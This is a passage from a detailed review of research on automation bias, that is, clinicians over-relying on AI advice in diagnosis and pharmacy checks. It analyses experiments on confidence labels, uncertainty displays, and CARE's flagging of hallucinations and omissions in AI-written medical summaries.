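Some of this stubbornness comes from the scoring. Küper's team counted any position from 41 to 60 on the 100-point slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the advice seriously but was recorded as unchanged. The order of events probably matters more, because these dermatologists gave an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a clinician with a draft usually reads the AI's version first. The study is therefore a better guide to how clinicians use AI as a second opinion than to how they review AI-written drafts.

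Dermatology physicians changed their answers much more often after seeing written advice, even though they again answered first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 of them 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model and cites medical sources, and could change their own. The wrong advice came from CORA's own mistakes, not planted errors. Physicians who had been wrong took correct advice 64.3% of the time, compared with 10% in Küper's study. Those who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% there.

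Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians used the advice selectively, because automation bias would have meant near-total deference to wrong answers. That threshold is too high, because physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong, and any of those could matter in a hospital. With only 48 such decisions, the true rate at which physicians keep a right answer despite wrong advice could be anywhere from about 51% to 78%. The two dermatology studies also differ in too many ways to show that text is more persuasive than a slider. For instance, CORA cited sources, and its users answered questions about treatment as well as diagnosis.

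In pathology, ignoring good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists read 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. With AI, they detected 88.8% of invasive carcinomas, up from 82.7%. They still missed a carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings. The AI had also missed it in 19 of these, but had detected it in the other 16.

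Over-reliance on the AI explains at most five of those 19 readings, the number in which the pathologists had found the carcinoma without AI. In 15 other readings, the AI correctly reported a carcinoma and the pathologist downgraded it to high-grade dysplasia, an abnormality that can precede cancer. Pathologists therefore missed more carcinomas by rejecting correct output than by abandoning their own correct diagnosis. They also corrected the AI on all three slides where it had wrongly reported a carcinoma, including two it had marked as high-confidence.

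People may not notice whether advice has made their judgement better or worse. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 preclinical medical students to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students could tell that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was an improvement. Practising clinicians may judge this more accurately.

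The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers compare wrong output with:

| Study | Task | Compared with | Score in that condition | Score with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, reported by Sánchez (most experienced readers) | Rating mammograms | Right AI suggestion | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Reasoning about written cases | Sound AI advice | 84.9% | 73.3% (only half the cases had errors) |
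| Taib and colleagues | Detecting cancer on mammograms | No AI | 71% | 39% |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | Treatment decisions | No AI | 62% | 50% |
| Küper and colleagues | Classifying skin lesions | Own answer moments earlier | 51% | 44% |

Only the last three rows compare the harm with a baseline of clinicians working alone, and in those rows performance dropped by 7 to 32 points. The drop was smallest where the clinician answered first and largest where the software silently failed to mark a cancer. That failure is the most similar of the three to an omission in a draft, although the study used images.

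### How far the results carry over to a hospital

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in a hospital. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the cases in one group, and Dratsch's team put them into 12 of the 40 test suggestions. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the test set Taib and colleagues used included 14 cases with false positives as well as the 14 missed cancers.

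Whether AI appears to help or harm can depend on the error rate chosen for the experiment. In Küper's study, right advice raised accuracy by 3.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1. With 5 of the 24 suggestions wrong, the net gain was one point. If the dermatologists had responded the same way at other error rates, the gain would have been about 2.6 points with 5% of suggestions wrong and zero with 31% wrong. With half of them wrong, accuracy would have fallen by 2 points. An average score is therefore a poor guide to a tool with a different error rate, and the separate results for right and wrong advice are more useful. Those results would also shift with the error rate, because people adjust their trust as they learn how often a tool fails.

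An error in every second AI-written draft is plausible, but serious errors at that rate would be unrealistic. In the proofreading experiment, Shen and colleagues described their error rate as "artificially enriched". Their test set had 64 errors per 100 reports, whereas a language model found about 15 per 100 when they ran it on 800 ordinary, unreviewed reports. The model will have missed some errors, so the real gap is probably smaller than fourfold.

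Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues as evidence that tests with planted defects can overstate how often errors are caught. One likely reason is that AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard. The six carcinomas behind the shared misses in the pathology study had damaged tissue, awkward cuts or an unusual appearance. Küper's team, by contrast, chose the lesions for wrong advice at random. An error planted in an easy case is more likely to look wrong. If the clinician accepts it anyway, the measured harm is also greater, because the clinician would probably have been right without the AI.

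To make planted errors subtle, researchers in a 2026 mammography study shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by a single category and didn't tell the six radiologists (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*). This avoids absurd suggestions but makes all the errors the same size, whereas a language model can get a dose wrong by a factor of ten in one draft and omit a sentence in the next. Half the examinations in that study were malignant, and AuntMinnieEurope notes that the AI's error rate was far above that of deployed systems.

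None of the experiments with planted errors put a patient at risk, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Participants had less reason to be careful than a doctor who will have to treat the patient, but they also had fewer interruptions and no clinic running late. A clinician reviewing a visit note has met the patient and may remember that nobody mentioned diabetes, which a reader of a written case cannot do. In a hospital, other people may also catch an error after the clinician signs, as the nurse did for the London patient whose record wrongly listed diabetes. The catch rate at signing therefore doesn't measure how many errors cause harm.

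People who know researchers are watching probably check more carefully than usual. The radiologists in Shen's study knew they were looking for errors, and even participants who aren't told about planted errors may guess that a study of AI will include some. The catch rates in these experiments are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Dratsch's study may be an exception, since the run of ten correct suggestions encouraged readers to trust what followed.

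Rare errors are especially hard to study in small experiments. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a set of 20 drafts will usually contain none. Researchers then have to raise the error rate, which changes the behaviour they want to measure. The test of an AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* had no defective drafts at the 2% rate and only one at 5%, so it could not measure how many rare errors got through.

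Evans and colleagues avoided much of this by mixing their test mammograms into ordinary screening work. A hospital could do something similar with AI drafts if someone removed each planted error before the draft reached a real record. At one planted error per 100 drafts, observing 100 errors would take 10,000 drafts. The 31 physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in two months, so a group of that size could review 10,000 drafts in under three months.

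## Experiments on confidence labels

In most of the experiments above, wrong advice looked the same as correct advice. A confidence label should distinguish the two, so that clinicians check most carefully where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who had used a diagnostic model said it should indicate when it was unsure, which would probably have changed how much they trusted its suggestions. The experiments below put labels on diagnostic advice, medical images and pill bottles, but none put them on a hospital summary or a visit note.

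### Where a confidence estimate comes from

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and gives each candidate for the next one a probability. Software can combine the probabilities of the chosen words into a score for a sentence. The score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the sentence is true. "No known drug allergies" is so common in medical notes that a model may write it with high probability about a patient who is allergic to penicillin. A model with strong evidence of a heart attack may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which lowers the score of either wording.

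Image classifiers also produce probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports a study in which 12 dermatologists saw a classifier's verdict, melanoma or harmless mole, with a confidence figure from 0% to 100% based on its probability for that verdict. Even a figure like this can be hard to interpret. With only two possible answers, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%. If developers stretch the range from 50% to 100% so that it runs from 0% to 100%, a verdict with a 75% probability appears as "50%", which a reader could take to mean that both answers are equally likely.

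Developers can also prompt the model for a confidence score, or run it several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten versions of a summary give the same drug dose, the label might be 90%. This exposes errors that vary from run to run, but if the model misreads the chart the same way every time, the error will still get a high confidence label. Developers can also have other models rate the output, which works best when the models don't make the same mistakes.

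A model's confidence may hardly differ between its right and wrong answers. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), the gap was only 0.9 to 2.3 points without a supporting argument from a clinician. When an attending physician supplied a valid argument, the gap grew from 2.1 to 11.5 points. The larger gap is little help to a reviewer, who needs the label before working out the answer.

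The same draft can also have different accurate confidence labels, depending on whether the label covers each sentence or the whole summary. The discharge summaries in Bedi and colleagues' tests averaged about 36 sentences. If each sentence has a 99% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, a 36-sentence summary has about a 70% chance (0.99^36) of being entirely right.

### Why calibration matters

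Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions and labels 80 of them "95%" and the other 20 "60%". If the labels are well calibrated, 76 of the first group and 12 of the second are right. Of the 12 errors, four are labeled "95%". So even with well-calibrated labels, a third of the errors come with a number that encourages the clinician to move on.

Now suppose the AI is overconfident, and only 85% of the suggestions marked "95%" are right. The clinician sees the same labels, but there are now 12 errors under the high label and still eight under the low one. Using the invented catch rates from the discussion of flags, if reviewers catch 70% of errors marked as doubtful and 30% of the rest, they catch 57% of all errors with the calibrated labels and 46% with the overconfident ones. They would catch 50% without labels, so setting one group of labels 10 points too high is enough to make the display worse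 than having no labels.

Researchers often summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of items at each confidence level. Here it is 8 percentage points, because 80% of the labels are off by 10 points and the rest are exact. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research that found modern neural networks poorly calibrated, with high-confidence predictions that are often wrong.

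Good calibration isn't enough to make a label useful. The first AI was right 88% of the time, so it could have marked every suggestion "88%" and been perfectly calibrated, but the clinician would have learned nothing about which ones to check.

### Traffic lights on ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test on AI-written text is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026 by the team behind the earlier trial of 44 AI-trained physicians. In the new study, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, and a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

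The group with the confidence labels scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The labels probably helped, but the true benefit could be small or large. In the team's earlier trial, putting errors into half the cases lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 would recover about half of such a loss. The comparison is loose because the second trial used a newer model and compared different groups.

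The trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the colour of each light was chosen. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the ratings were averaged. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95, 90 and 60 would average about 82 and give red, while ratings of 95, 90 and 85 would average 90 and give orange.

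These rules are cautious, and even a green light came with a standard safety warning. This is a sensible way to avoid false reassurance, but green lights were probably rare, so the trial is a poor test of what happens when a wrong answer gets a high-confidence label.

One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was judging advice from the same model. The planted errors may have hidden this weakness, because GPT-5.1 had a good chance of detecting errors it had not made. It may well rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two raters may share those mistakes if they were trained on similar text. The lights were therefore probably better at picking out wrong advice in this trial than they would be in a hospital.

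The design also doesn't show which part of the display helped, because the benchmark figure, the percentage and the colour all appeared together. No group received a plain warning that the advice might contain errors. Physicians may have used the lights to decide which recommendations to check, or the whole display may have made them more careful with every case. A group that saw lights in random colours would have helped separate these explanations.

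The published result is a single average over the six cases, with no separate figures for sound and flawed advice. That leaves open whether the labels made physicians reject good recommendations. Since half the cases were flawed, several combinations of effects would produce the same 7.6 points, and they would have very different consequences where flawed advice is rarer:

| Assumed effect on cases with sound advice | Effect on flawed cases needed to average +7.6 | Average effect if only 5% of cases are flawed |
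|---|---|---|
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +0.8 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | −3.7 points |

In the last row, labels that helped in the trial would do harm in a hospital, because physicians would lose a little on each of the many sound cases. A secondary aim in the registration is to compare the effect across confidence signals, which would help show which row is closest.

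### Pharmacists checking pills

A trial with pharmacists gives separate results for right and wrong advice, although it used images of pills, not text. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025), 30 US pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each made 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI that used ticks and crosses to show whether the pills matched.

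Half the pharmacists also saw an uncertainty plot. The AI made 50 predictions for each bottle, randomly switching off parts of its network each time, and the plot showed how much the results varied. It was a solid green bar when the predictions agreed and a spread of colours when they didn't. The researchers included many mistakes on purpose. Of the 100 bottles, 24 held the wrong pills, and the AI gave the wrong advice on 18.

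Pharmacists decided correctly 91.3% of the time alone, 94.2% with the AI's advice and 93.1% with the advice and the plot. The plot thus slightly lowered overall accuracy, but it changed which mistakes people made. The counts below follow from the published percentages, with 15 pharmacists in each group:

| What the AI did | Checks in each group | Wrong decisions with advice alone | Wrong decisions with advice and plot |
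|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejected a misfilled bottle | 330 | 27 | 13 |
| Wrongly approved a misfilled bottle | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Rightly approved a correct bottle | 900 | 7 | 53 |
| Wrongly rejected a correct bottle | 240 | 45 | 33 |
| All | 1,500 | 86 | 104 |

Pharmacists accepted 18 misfilled bottles with the plot and 34 without it, but they also rejected more correctly filled bottles, 86 compared with 52. In a pharmacy, each of those rejections would mean another check.

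When the AI wrongly advised approving a misfilled bottle, pharmacists rejected 83.3% of such bottles with the uncertainty plot and 76.7% without it. Lester concludes that showing uncertainty protected them against bad advice, but the difference is two judgements out of 30 and could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in dangerous mistakes came from bottles that the AI had rightly rejected, where the plot seems to have made pharmacists more willing to follow good advice.

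The plot also couldn't have helped a pharmacist tell wrong approvals from correct ones. It showed high certainty for every approval, right or wrong, according to Kim, Marshall and colleagues in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. The AI may have been so certain because the pills looked alike. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* that 93% of the errors in a later set of images involved confusing pills of the same colour and shape.

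Pharmacists with the plot nevertheless rejected more of the bottles the AI had approved, whether the approval was right or wrong. Lester suggests that seeing uncertainty on some bottles reminded them that the AI could fail. If so, the plot worked partly as a general warning, which would explain the 53 needless rejections under solid green bars. But the pharmacists with the plot were also younger (36 on average, against 43), and only one had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. With 15 people in a group, one or two very cautious pharmacists could also account for many of the 53 rejections.

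Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how rare misfilled bottles are. Suppose 1.5% of bottles are misfilled and the overall rates from the trial hold. Out of 10,000 bottles, the plot would stop about seven more of the 150 misfilled ones and cause about 290 more needless rejections. A pharmacy might accept 40 extra checks to keep one patient from getting the wrong drug, if staff kept taking the rejections seriously. The estimate is rough because the researchers selected images the AI got wrong, which lowered its accuracy from 98.5% on ordinary images to 79% in the trial.

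Eye tracking in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that the pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds with the plot, and 0.80 seconds with the ticks and crosses alone or with no AI. The researchers interpret the longer time as added mental work and recommend a simpler display. It could equally reflect better checking, and the pharmacists were quicker overall with the plot. When the AI wrongly rejected a bottle, for instance, they took 7.6 seconds with the plot and 9.3 without it.

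Pharmacists looked at the plot last in 50.6% of checks. They looked last at one of the pill images in 35% of checks with the plot, down from 68% with the ticks and crosses alone. Many seem to have examined the pills first and then consulted the AI's certainty before deciding. This order is reasonable if the plot is reliable, but the solid green bars on misfilled bottles could have reassured a pharmacist who had just begun to doubt the pills.

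Kim and colleagues also asked the pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI after every bottle. Average trust was 77 out of 100 with the plot and 70 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, though trust at the end was significantly higher with the plot. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, trust fell more sharply with the plot, perhaps because the AI had seemed so certain. When the AI correctly rejected a misfilled bottle, trust also fell with the plot but rose without it. The plot had shown a wide spread for 16 of those 22 bottles, so pharmacists trusted the AI less for being unsure even when it was right.

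The pharmacists could adjust their trust because the software told them after each check whether they had been right. Physicians who sign summaries rarely get such feedback. If they accept a wrong statement marked "95%", they may never learn of the error, and so have no reason to trust later "95%" labels less.

### More trust without proof of better checking

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested software that outlines infected areas on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the spine and marks the parts of the outline that may be wrong on a coloured map. Nine physicians reviewed 30 scans, half with the map and half without. With the map, their mean trust in the AI rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and mean review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds.

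The study didn't measure whether the physicians found more errors with the map. Ten of the scans had good outlines, ten had middling ones and ten had poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but the published averages combine all three groups. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher with the map, at 3.7 instead of 3.4, although the map doesn't improve an outline, so some of the added trust may have been undeserved. Trust rose most among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, and they are probably the least able to spot a bad outline.

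Duan and colleagues report that the map "accurately flagged erroneous regions" in 80% of obvious AI failures. That was four of five scans, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The figure also measures only the software's performance, not whether the physicians noticed the marked regions.

In the third of scans with the lowest uncertainty on the map, 2.1% of image points were wrong, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. The expected calibration error was 9.2 points, slightly larger than in the invented overconfident example. A warning threshold set in advance caught 84% of unreliable outlines, and 71% of its warnings were right. Physicians may have saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas. But about one in ten unflagged outlines was unreliable, and the researchers suggest letting scans without a warning proceed to automated measurement and surgical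 planning. A physician who works faster because the map shows little uncertainty could miss those errors.

Research on melanoma has also found that a display can raise trust without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues gave dermatologists an AI that explained its diagnoses in dermatological terms. They report that, compared with an AI without explanations, it increased the dermatologists' trust and their confidence in their own diagnoses. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnostic accuracy more when it came with confidence scores.

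### Whether high and low labels have equal effects

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI that was 81% accurate and showed more information at each stage. High confidence scores raised trust but led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made clinicians trust and agree with the AI less and take longer to reach a diagnosis.

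This evidence suggests that high-confidence labels make clinicians less accurate and low-confidence labels slow them down, but the design may exaggerate both effects. Clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the AI, so agreeing took less work. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a display from practice or tiredness. And an AI tends to be less confident about difficult images, which would slow clinicians down even if they saw no score.

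People also feel surer of their own decisions when the label shows higher confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people, not identified as clinicians, who rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right made about half as much difference to their ratings. The effects are small, but a reviewer who feels surer because of the label has less reason to open the chart. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by contrast, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people answering questions with AI help switched their answers. Labels may therefore affect people's confidence in their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

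Less experienced clinicians may be more vulnerable to a misleading number. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast-imaging cases alongside an AI estimate of the patient's risk. Such an estimate describes the patient, not the AI's certainty, but it can influence a reader in a similar way. Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it didn't. Advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The others' rate, calculated from the published totals, fell from 77% to 45%. Residents as a whole had much less confidence in the misleading estimates (a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the others), so distrusting an estimate doesn't reliably keep less experienced residents from being misled by it.

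Other reassuring cues can also make clinicians more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. In the 2026 study of CORA, the language model system that cites medical sources, Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each cited source supported the answer. When physicians judged that at least one did, they took up correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The physicians made these judgements themselves, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have been readier to see support for it. Unlike a cited source, a confidence label usually gives clinicians no way to inspect the reasons behind it.

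Low confidence labels can make clinicians less attentive over time, as false flags do, even when the labels are perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, a clinician who checked all 20 suggestions marked "60%" would find that 12 were right. A developer could show only the low labels, but clinicians might then treat a missing label as reassurance. None of these experiments compared that design with one that shows every label.

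The best response to a label also depends on how sure the clinician is. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. When they were least confident, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 51%, about the same as guessing, and the AI's was 75%. When they were most confident, theirs was 90% and the AI's was 82%. The AI's confidence had little correlation with theirs, so a label could give them new information. But if the label showed 80% confidence, an unsure dermatologist would often be right to follow the AI, while a very confident one would usually do better to keep their own diagnosis.

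## Experiments on highlighting doubtful or missing content

Highlighting shows clinicians where to look for problems in a summary, whereas a confidence label on the whole summary indicates only how much to worry. How much highlighting helps a reviewer depends on what it stands for, and highlights that look the same can mean quite different things.

Software highlights text for different reasons. A drug dose may be in bold only because doses matter. In the CT drafts that Acosta and colleagues tested, the highlighting marked abnormal findings, whether they were right or wrong. Other software highlights the facts that support an answer. Flags are meant to mark doubtful statements, which these other highlights do not do, but they work only if the software can distinguish wrong statements from right ones. Readers can also mistake one kind of highlight for another, for instance by assuming that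 somebody has verified a dose because it is in bold.

### How CARE decides what to flag

CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues, flags possible hallucinations in red and possible omissions in blue. It works on a finished summary and doesn't change the text.

A language model called the judge, GPT-5-mini, rates each summary sentence as supported, partly supported or unsupported. It does this five times. CARE counts the ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and averages them into a support score. The judge rates each source sentence in the same way for importance (does it belong in a summary?) and for coverage (does the summary contain it?). Two rules then decide the flags:

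- A summary sentence gets a red flag if its support score is at or below a threshold, λ.
- A source sentence gets a blue flag if its importance score is at least τ and its non-coverage score (1 minus coverage) is at least γ.

For visit notes, λ was 0.70, so two ratings of "supported" and three of "partly supported" were just low enough for a flag. The threshold γ was 0.05, so even a single "partly covered" among the five ratings exceeded it, with a non-coverage score of 0.1.

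CARE needs documents with known errors to set the thresholds. A stronger model, GPT-5, labels every hallucination and omission in these calibration documents, using a human-written summary as its guide to what is important. CARE then chooses thresholds that should keep the rate of missed errors below a target, α. Bedi and colleagues mostly set α to 15%, which they describe as a moderate target and not a clinical recommendation.

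For hallucinations, a document counts as a failure if even one hallucinated sentence has no flag. If *m* of the *n* calibration documents fail, CARE picks the lowest λ, and so the fewest flags, for which

(*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next document as a failure, which guards against a calibration sample that happens to contain few failures. With 350 calibration documents and a 15% target, up to 51 can fail, because (51 + 1)/(350 + 1) is 14.8%. If new documents resemble the calibration documents, the chance that a new summary contains an unflagged hallucination is at most 15%.

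For omissions, CARE aims for 95% confidence that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions get no flag. It tests pairs of τ and γ in a fixed order, starting with those that flag almost everything, and stops at the first pair for which it cannot rule out a true average above 15%. It then uses the earlier pair that flags the fewest sentences. The method needs at least 19 calibration documents, because even a perfect result on 18 would leave slightly more than the permitted 5% doubt (0.85^18 is 5.4%).

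CARE has to choose τ and γ together. When the researchers set the importance threshold alone and then added a coverage rule, the software missed an average of 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on the type of document, because the coverage rule removed flags that the importance threshold relied on.

### A worked example

Bedi and colleagues show CARE's full output for a visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure. CARE flagged six of the 33 sentences in the AI summary. GPT-5 had labelled two of those six as unsupported and the other 31 sentences in the summary as supported, so by GPT-5's labels CARE caught both hallucinations and raised four false alarms.

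One of the two hallucinations was an instruction for the patient to monitor his blood pressure and report any changes (support score 0.10). The other was a claim that the nurse would review his medications and explain how to take them (0.50), but the doctor had said only that the nurse would come in and see him. The false alarms included a sentence about scheduling a follow-up appointment (0.00) and one about monitoring the patient and reporting concerns (0.10).

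At least two of the false alarms look more like mistakes in GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 accepted a sentence about a follow-up appointment, though the doctor doesn't appear to propose one in the conversation. It also accepted one sentence about monitoring and reporting but rejected another that said nearly the same thing. If both labels are wrong, four of the six flags were right. All six flagged sentences concern the plan, where language models tend to add standard advice that nobody gave, as GPT-4 did in the emergency summaries studied by Williams and colleagues.

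Another possible error got no flag. The doctor prescribed "an extra dose of lasix", which suggests that the patient was already taking this diuretic, but the summary lists it under new medications with a perfect support score. The conversation doesn't make clear whether the drug was new, so a clinician would have to check the medication list.

CARE also put blue flags on six of the 38 turns in the conversation, including the two that GPT-5 classified as omissions. In one, the doctor noted that the patient had no vision problems after cataract surgery. In the other, the doctor said that all was well after that surgery and the removal of a skin cancer. GPT-5 classified the other four flagged turns as covered by the summary.

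Bedi and colleagues write that a clinician would read the six flagged sentences and six flagged turns instead of the full encounter. That would save time, but the other 27 sentences, including the one about Lasix, would enter the record unread.

### What the guarantee allows

The table gives CARE's results on medical documents at the 15% target, measured against GPT-5's labels.

| Source text | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations flagged | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Source sentences flagged | Omissions flagged | Summaries with an unflagged omission |
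|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 24% | 83% | 6% | 26% | 90% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversation | 14% | 88% | 12% | 29% | 89% | 12% |
| Hospital record, for a hospital course summary | 14% | 86% | 13% | 62% | 90% | 63% |
| Several notes, for a discharge summary | 23% | 95% | 13% | 66% | 91% | 94% |

CARE met its targets on average for all four kinds of document, while simpler methods often missed them. Off-the-shelf detectors at their default threshold missed the hallucination target in five of seven tests. Withholding whole summaries that seemed doubtful would also have met that target, but one such rule would have rejected between 28% and 84% of summaries.

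CARE leaves many errors unflagged even when it meets the target. Out of 1,000 discharge summaries, about 130 would contain a hallucination that CARE had not flagged. The omission target limits the share of omissions missed, so CARE can meet it and still miss at least one omission in nearly every long document. It missed at least one in 94% of discharge summaries.

Long records also get too many flags to be useful. For a discharge summary, CARE flagged an average of 236 out of 358 source sentences, and about a fifth of the flagged sentences repeated something already flagged. In a sample of 16 hospital records, GPT-5 classified 574 of 1,808 source sentences as important and found 279 of those missing from the summary, so omissions made up about 15% of the source. If CARE flags 62% of such a record to catch 90% of the omissions, a little over one flag in five points to an omission. These counts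 suggest that the omission rates of 49% and 61% that Bedi and colleagues give for hospital records are shares of the important sentences, not of the whole source.

The guarantee also holds only for errors as GPT-5 defines them. Two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents themselves, and CARE had flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences they identified (73 of 83, counting a sentence twice if both marked it). But among 15 visit notes, one clinician found three with an unflagged hallucination and the other found four (20% and 27%). Both rates are above the target, although 15 notes are too few to show that CARE would miss it in general.

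GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also miss the same errors, since the same company trained both. GPT-5 missed 19 hallucinations that clinicians had found in visit notes, and GPT-5-mini, the judge, had given seven of them a perfect support score. When the researchers simulated wrong GPT-5 labels mainly on sentences that the judge also accepted, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 13% to 27%. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by having clinicians label its calibration documents.

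Changing the model that writes the summaries can greatly change the number of flags. CARE flagged 14% of the sentences in visit notes written by Llama 3.3, but had to flag 62% of those written by GPT-5 to meet the same target. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the other models wrote more sentences that the judge rated as only partly supported. A hospital that switched models could find most of each note highlighted in red.

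### What clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested how clinicians reviewed summaries with and without CARE. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 visit notes and hospital course summaries. They saw flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. In every review, they highlighted important source content that was missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

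| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Fall in omission rate after editing | about 12 points | about 12 points |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The study's main result, a rise in covered omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%, doesn't measure better review, because an omission counts as covered once CARE flags it, whether or not the clinician looks at the flag. CARE's flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions. If clinicians had ignored every flag and still found 50.4% of omissions, as they did without CARE, and if their findings were unrelated to CARE's, they would have found 50.4% of the 43.3% that CARE missed. That would add 21.8% of all omissions and bring the total to 78.5%, close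 to the published 79.0%.

The clinicians' own detection of omissions is a better measure, and it rose by only 9.9 percentage points with flags, which could be chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test for improvement). The three clinicians' detection rates rose from 70% to 71%, from 63% to 76% and from 20% to 33%. With only three readers who differ this much, the average is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

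The published figures imply that clinicians highlighted about 67% of the omissions that CARE had flagged and 52% of those it had not, compared with 50% when they had no flags. The flags seem to have helped clinicians catch flagged omissions without making them miss more of the rest, although the flagged omissions may have been easier to see anyway. The clinicians' task was also to look for missing content, which gave them more reason to keep reading unflagged text than a physician has when signing summaries at the end of a shift.

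Clinicians saw about 25 blue flags per review, of which 17.7% matched an omission on GPT-5's list. But they highlighted 52% of the flagged sentences themselves, and only 15.2% of everything they highlighted matched the list. They evidently thought that much more belonged in the summaries than GPT-5 had listed. The list may have been too short, since its measure of importance was based on a single reference summary. The low match rate therefore doesn't show that the unmatched flags wasted clinicians' time.

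The extra omissions that clinicians noticed with CARE do not seem to have made the final summaries more complete. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 points both with and without flags. The automated check could have missed a small difference, and no clinician scored the edited summaries.

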